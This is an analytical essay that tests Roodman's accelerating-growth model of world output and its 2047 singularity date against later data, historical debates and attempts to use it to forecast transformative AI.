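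The emphasis of the paper's abstract has changed. In the original 2020 version, which the blog (Roughly) Daily (2020) quoted that June, Roodman opens with questions about the human past, including whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-offs. He notes that the model does not predict the surge of the 19th century or the stable growth of recent decades. He also explains how adding natural resources to the model can turn explosion into implosion, and concludes that the world economy tends toward instability over the long term.

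The abstract of the version posted in May 2026 opens with Kahneman and Tversky and the forecast of 2.5% or less. It no longer mentions the model's failures or the implosion, though both are still in the body of the paper. Roodman instead stresses that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. He is also more cautious about instability, writing that the world system "may be less stable" than traditional theory and the past two centuries suggest. He made these changes some time between June 2020 and May 2026. Neither abstract mentions AI, although Roodman names it in both the paper and the post as the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

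## How far the date can be trusted

Treating 2047 as a forecast makes it possible to check the model against past growth. Roodman does not offer the date as a forecast, but he ran the first of these checks himself.

### Tests of fit

Roodman calculated the percentile of each figure in the series among the outcomes the model allows, given the figure before it. A figure at the 95th percentile is higher than 95% of those outcomes. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high percentile should be no more likely than usual after another high one.

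The preferred fit passes the test for evenly spread percentiles, but perhaps only because it has so few observations, since the fits that use annual data fail. It fails the test for independence because its percentiles are correlated over time (p = 0.007). If the model were right, a correlation this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

A stricter version of the test fits the model only to the data before each figure. Roodman reports in the post that output of $741 billion in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the paths that start in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years include some of the industrial revolution. The chance of three given figures in a row all being above the 90th percentile is one in 1,000. The last four figures, from 1990 to 2019, are all low.

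The model's errors persist for generations. Growth was faster than the model predicts for about a century, and has now been slower for decades. But the model treats each shock as independent of the last, so a projection from 2019 assumes that the recent shortfall ends immediately.

### The receding date

The shortfall has also kept pushing the date back. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, warned against using the model to forecast AI. He also listed the dates the model gives when the data stop earlier:

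| Data up to | Median explosion year | Change from the previous fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2029 | – |
| 1950 | 2045 | 16 years later |
| 1960 | 2020 | 25 years earlier |
| 1970 | 2010 | 10 years earlier |
| 1980 | 2014 | 4 years later |
| 1990 | 2022 | 8 years later |
| 2000 | 2031 | 9 years later |
| 2010 | 2038 | 7 years later |
| 2019 | 2047 | 9 years later |

Four of these dates have already passed. The postwar boom brought the date forward by 35 years between the 1950 and 1970 fits, and slower growth since then has pushed it back by 37 years. For the past three decades, the predicted singularity has stayed about 30 years away, which Kokotajlo compared to the joke that fusion power is always 30 years away.

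The misses are not independent, because each fit reuses most of the same data and one long slowdown explains all the delays since 1970. A median date passing without a singularity also doesn't refute the model. Still, anyone relying on the latest fit at any time since 1970 would have expected the singularity too early, or at least earlier than the date from the next fit.

Part of the delay would occur even if the model's parameters stayed the same. If output grows by 3% a year, each passing year shortens the remaining wait by a little less than half a year, so the date moves slightly more than half a year later. Between the 1990 and 2019 fits, the date moved 25 years later in 29 years, which is faster than this, because the new data also changed the parameters.

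### Why the model expects 7% growth

The model predicts growth from the level of output and does not directly use the economy's recent growth rate. For each period, the next table compares the growth that the final fitted equation predicts from starting output with the average growth that followed in Roodman's data.

| Period | Growth implied by output at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
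| 1950–60 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation gives a growth rate of 7.1% for 2019, but output grew by 2.9%. The implied rate has risen in every period because output has risen, while actual growth peaked in the 1960s.

Unmeasured improvements in products could explain some of the gap. De Long's extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 amounts to about 0.7% a year. Adding that to the 2019 growth rate gives 3.6%, which is only half the rate the equation implies.

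In Roodman's model, the median date for growth to reach 30% a year is 2043. Davidson tested how much this date depends on the 7% starting rate by starting the model with slower growth in 2020. Starting from 3.5%, close to the recent world average, moved the median to about 2075. Starting from 2%, which is closer to growth in the richest economies, moved it to 2110 or later, and as late as 2140 by one method.

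The delays are so long because the time left before the singularity is 1/(B × growth rate), which is large when growth is slow. With B at 0.55, growth reaches 30% about six years before the singularity, so the wait for explosive growth is about six years less than the time left.

| Growth in 2020 | Wait for 30% growth, by the rule | Davidson's median year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20 years | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 46 years | about 2075 |
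| 2% | 85 years | 2110 or later |

The rule leaves out the shocks, which add some further delay. Under the equation, growth takes about 45 years to rise from 2% to 4%, another 23 to reach 8%, and another 11 to reach 16%. A model that starts at 7% therefore skips most of the time it takes to get from 2% to 24%, even though 7% is only about halfway when measured in doublings of the growth rate.

Davidson does not claim that his adjusted models are better. If growth has been unusually slow in recent decades, their starting growth rates are too low. The 2% version also assumes that poorer countries have no more catching up to do, so 3.5% is the fairer starting rate for world output in 2020. Either way, changing the starting rate shifts the date by far more than the 16-year margin Roodman gives for 2047.

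### Growth since 2019

Data since 2019, which Roodman did not have, allow a small test of his model. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives growth at market exchange rates of −3.0% in 2020, 6.5% in 2021, 3.4% in 2022, 2.8% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024, 2.9% in 2025 and 2.6% in 2026. Compounded, these rates make output about 19% higher in 2026 than in 2019.

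Roodman's series adjusts for price differences between countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer economies. The IMF's headline growth rates do the same, and for 2025 and 2026 they are about half a percentage point higher than the rates at market exchange rates. Adding half a point to each year's rate raises the total to about 24%.

On the model's path without shocks, output rises to 24% above its 2019 level by spring 2022 and about 80% above it by 2026. These figures are calculated from the parameters published in 2020, without refitting the model.

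Actual growth has fallen well short of the model's projection, but this doesn't refute the model. With the published parameters, about one in six of the model's random paths would have grown as little as the real economy did over these seven years. The model allows for such slow growth only because its shocks are so large. Apart from the pandemic slump and the rebound in 2021, actual growth has barely varied, and the model doesn't explain that steadiness.

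Putting estimated output for 2026 into Roodman's formula, with the parameters unchanged, moves the median explosion year to about 2051. Applying the rule for the time left to the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026 puts the singularity in the mid-2080s. Both calculations use the same B. The dates differ mainly because the first calculation infers current growth from the size of the economy, while the second uses the forecast.

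### Earlier slowdowns

Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns in growth ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. In his series, gross world product was the same in 500 as in 200, and lower in 1400 than in 1200. Someone who fitted the model in 1400 might have wrongly concluded that acceleration was over.

The current slowdown has lasted only about 60 years, but it is stronger evidence against the equation than two stagnant centuries in the Middle Ages. In the equation, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, which hardly changed during the medieval slowdowns. Since 1960, output has doubled three times. Under the equation, this should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell. The fall does not show that the slowdown is permanent.

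### Whether growth accelerated in ancient times

A more basic doubt is whether growth followed this kind of equation before modern times. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little support in the data for the idea that growth has risen with the size of the economy since the start of farming. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

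Michael Kremer and Roodman both took their population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE from McEvedy and Jones. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures to a single speculative paragraph in that decades-old book. When Garfinkel fitted an accelerating equation to population data up to 1700, his range for the scale effect ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. Zero, which means ordinary exponential growth, is well inside that range, and Roodman's 0.55 is just outside it. But Garfinkel treated random errors more simply than Roodman did, and he put little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

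In the comments below the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration but accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy. He pointed out that an error of 1.5 times in the population estimate for the year 1 could change the apparent pattern of growth.

An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could account for the apparent acceleration in Roodman's figures. In these figures, population grew 42-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1 and 2.6-fold in the 1,500 years after it. At the later rate, it would have grown roughly 600-fold in 10,000 years. But if the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, the later rate gives only 40-fold growth over 10,000 years, compared with 63-fold growth in the 10,000 years before, so growth did not accelerate. Roodman's error margin for that year is 75%, and an error that large would also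 remove nearly all of the acceleration in GWP.

Roodman's tests with scaled figures showed that errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date if the equation is right. Such errors matter more when judging whether the equation is right. If growth accelerated only once, around the industrial revolution, there is no long-standing trend to extrapolate.

Christiano thinks continuous acceleration is still the better default, because a model with separate eras, each with its own steady growth rate, needs more parameters and fits the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that data from this period cannot show which model is right, because growth would also speed up during a one-off transition. He thinks farming and industrial societies differ so much in their energy sources, institutions and research that one equation is unlikely to describe both.

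Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. He objected that Garfinkel often tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, which would make B equal to 1, although any B above zero is enough for a singularity. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, since his own model does not fit the industrial revolution well.

Growth could accelerate again even if past accelerations were episodic. Robin Hanson, an economist who modelled the past as a series of exponential eras, suggested that output in the next era might double in days or weeks. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps in the growth rate would, taken alone, make a third more likely than not. Neither argument supports 2047 in particular. Christiano wrote that the dates from Roodman's model are not trustworthy and that Roodman agrees. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, followed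 this debate and concluded in *A note on historical economic growth* that the data fit accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously.

Even continuous acceleration need not produce a date, as double-exponential growth shows. Ord gives a general test. If an economy of size Y grows at speed f(Y), the time it takes to reach infinity is

∫ dY / f(Y)

taken from its current size upwards. This time is finite when f(Y) is a power of Y greater than 1, as in Roodman's equation. It is infinite when f(Y) is Y × log Y, which gives double-exponential growth. Roodman's statistical test compared the power law only with constant exponential growth, so it supports acceleration more strongly than it supports a singularity.

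### Using the model to forecast AI

Some readers have nonetheless used the model to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, about ten times its current rate. On the model's median path, output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, so Kokotajlo calculated a median arrival date of 2037. He also roughly estimated a 20% chance by 2030 and 10% by 2027 from the faster paths.

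He did not recommend relying on these numbers. Because the predicted date of the singularity kept moving later, he suggested moving the median well beyond 2037 and widening the range on both sides. The calculation also assumes that growth will accelerate on schedule, although AI may be needed to restart the acceleration.

The long record is more useful as a reply to people who consider explosive growth too strange to take seriously. Davidson argues that 120 years of steady growth do not rule out another increase, because growth has risen so much over the long run. Based on historical trends alone, he would rely more on recent data for the near future and more on the long record for the distant future.

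Economists are more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the experts saw growth rates only for the 20th century, and the survey had no questions about advanced AI.

Newer growth estimates are mostly based on how AI might affect production and research, and they vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. In one, based on the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12% a year to output. Another follows the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests growth could reach 30% or more by the end of this decade.

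*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews economic models in which AI makes explosive growth plausible by automating research or replacing labour. It also reports a contrary result from the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for signs of an approaching acceleration in economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away.

So far AI has not visibly accelerated the world economy. The IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting the damage from higher oil and gas prices this year, according to ABC News, but still forecasts growth of only 3.1%. In April it projected that growth at market exchange rates would slow to 2.4% by 2031.

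Slow growth today does not rule out a sudden acceleration. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. While it is small, it hardly affects total growth. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. Such an acceleration could come well before 2047 and be much more abrupt than the model's smooth curve, and world output would show little sign of it until shortly beforehand.
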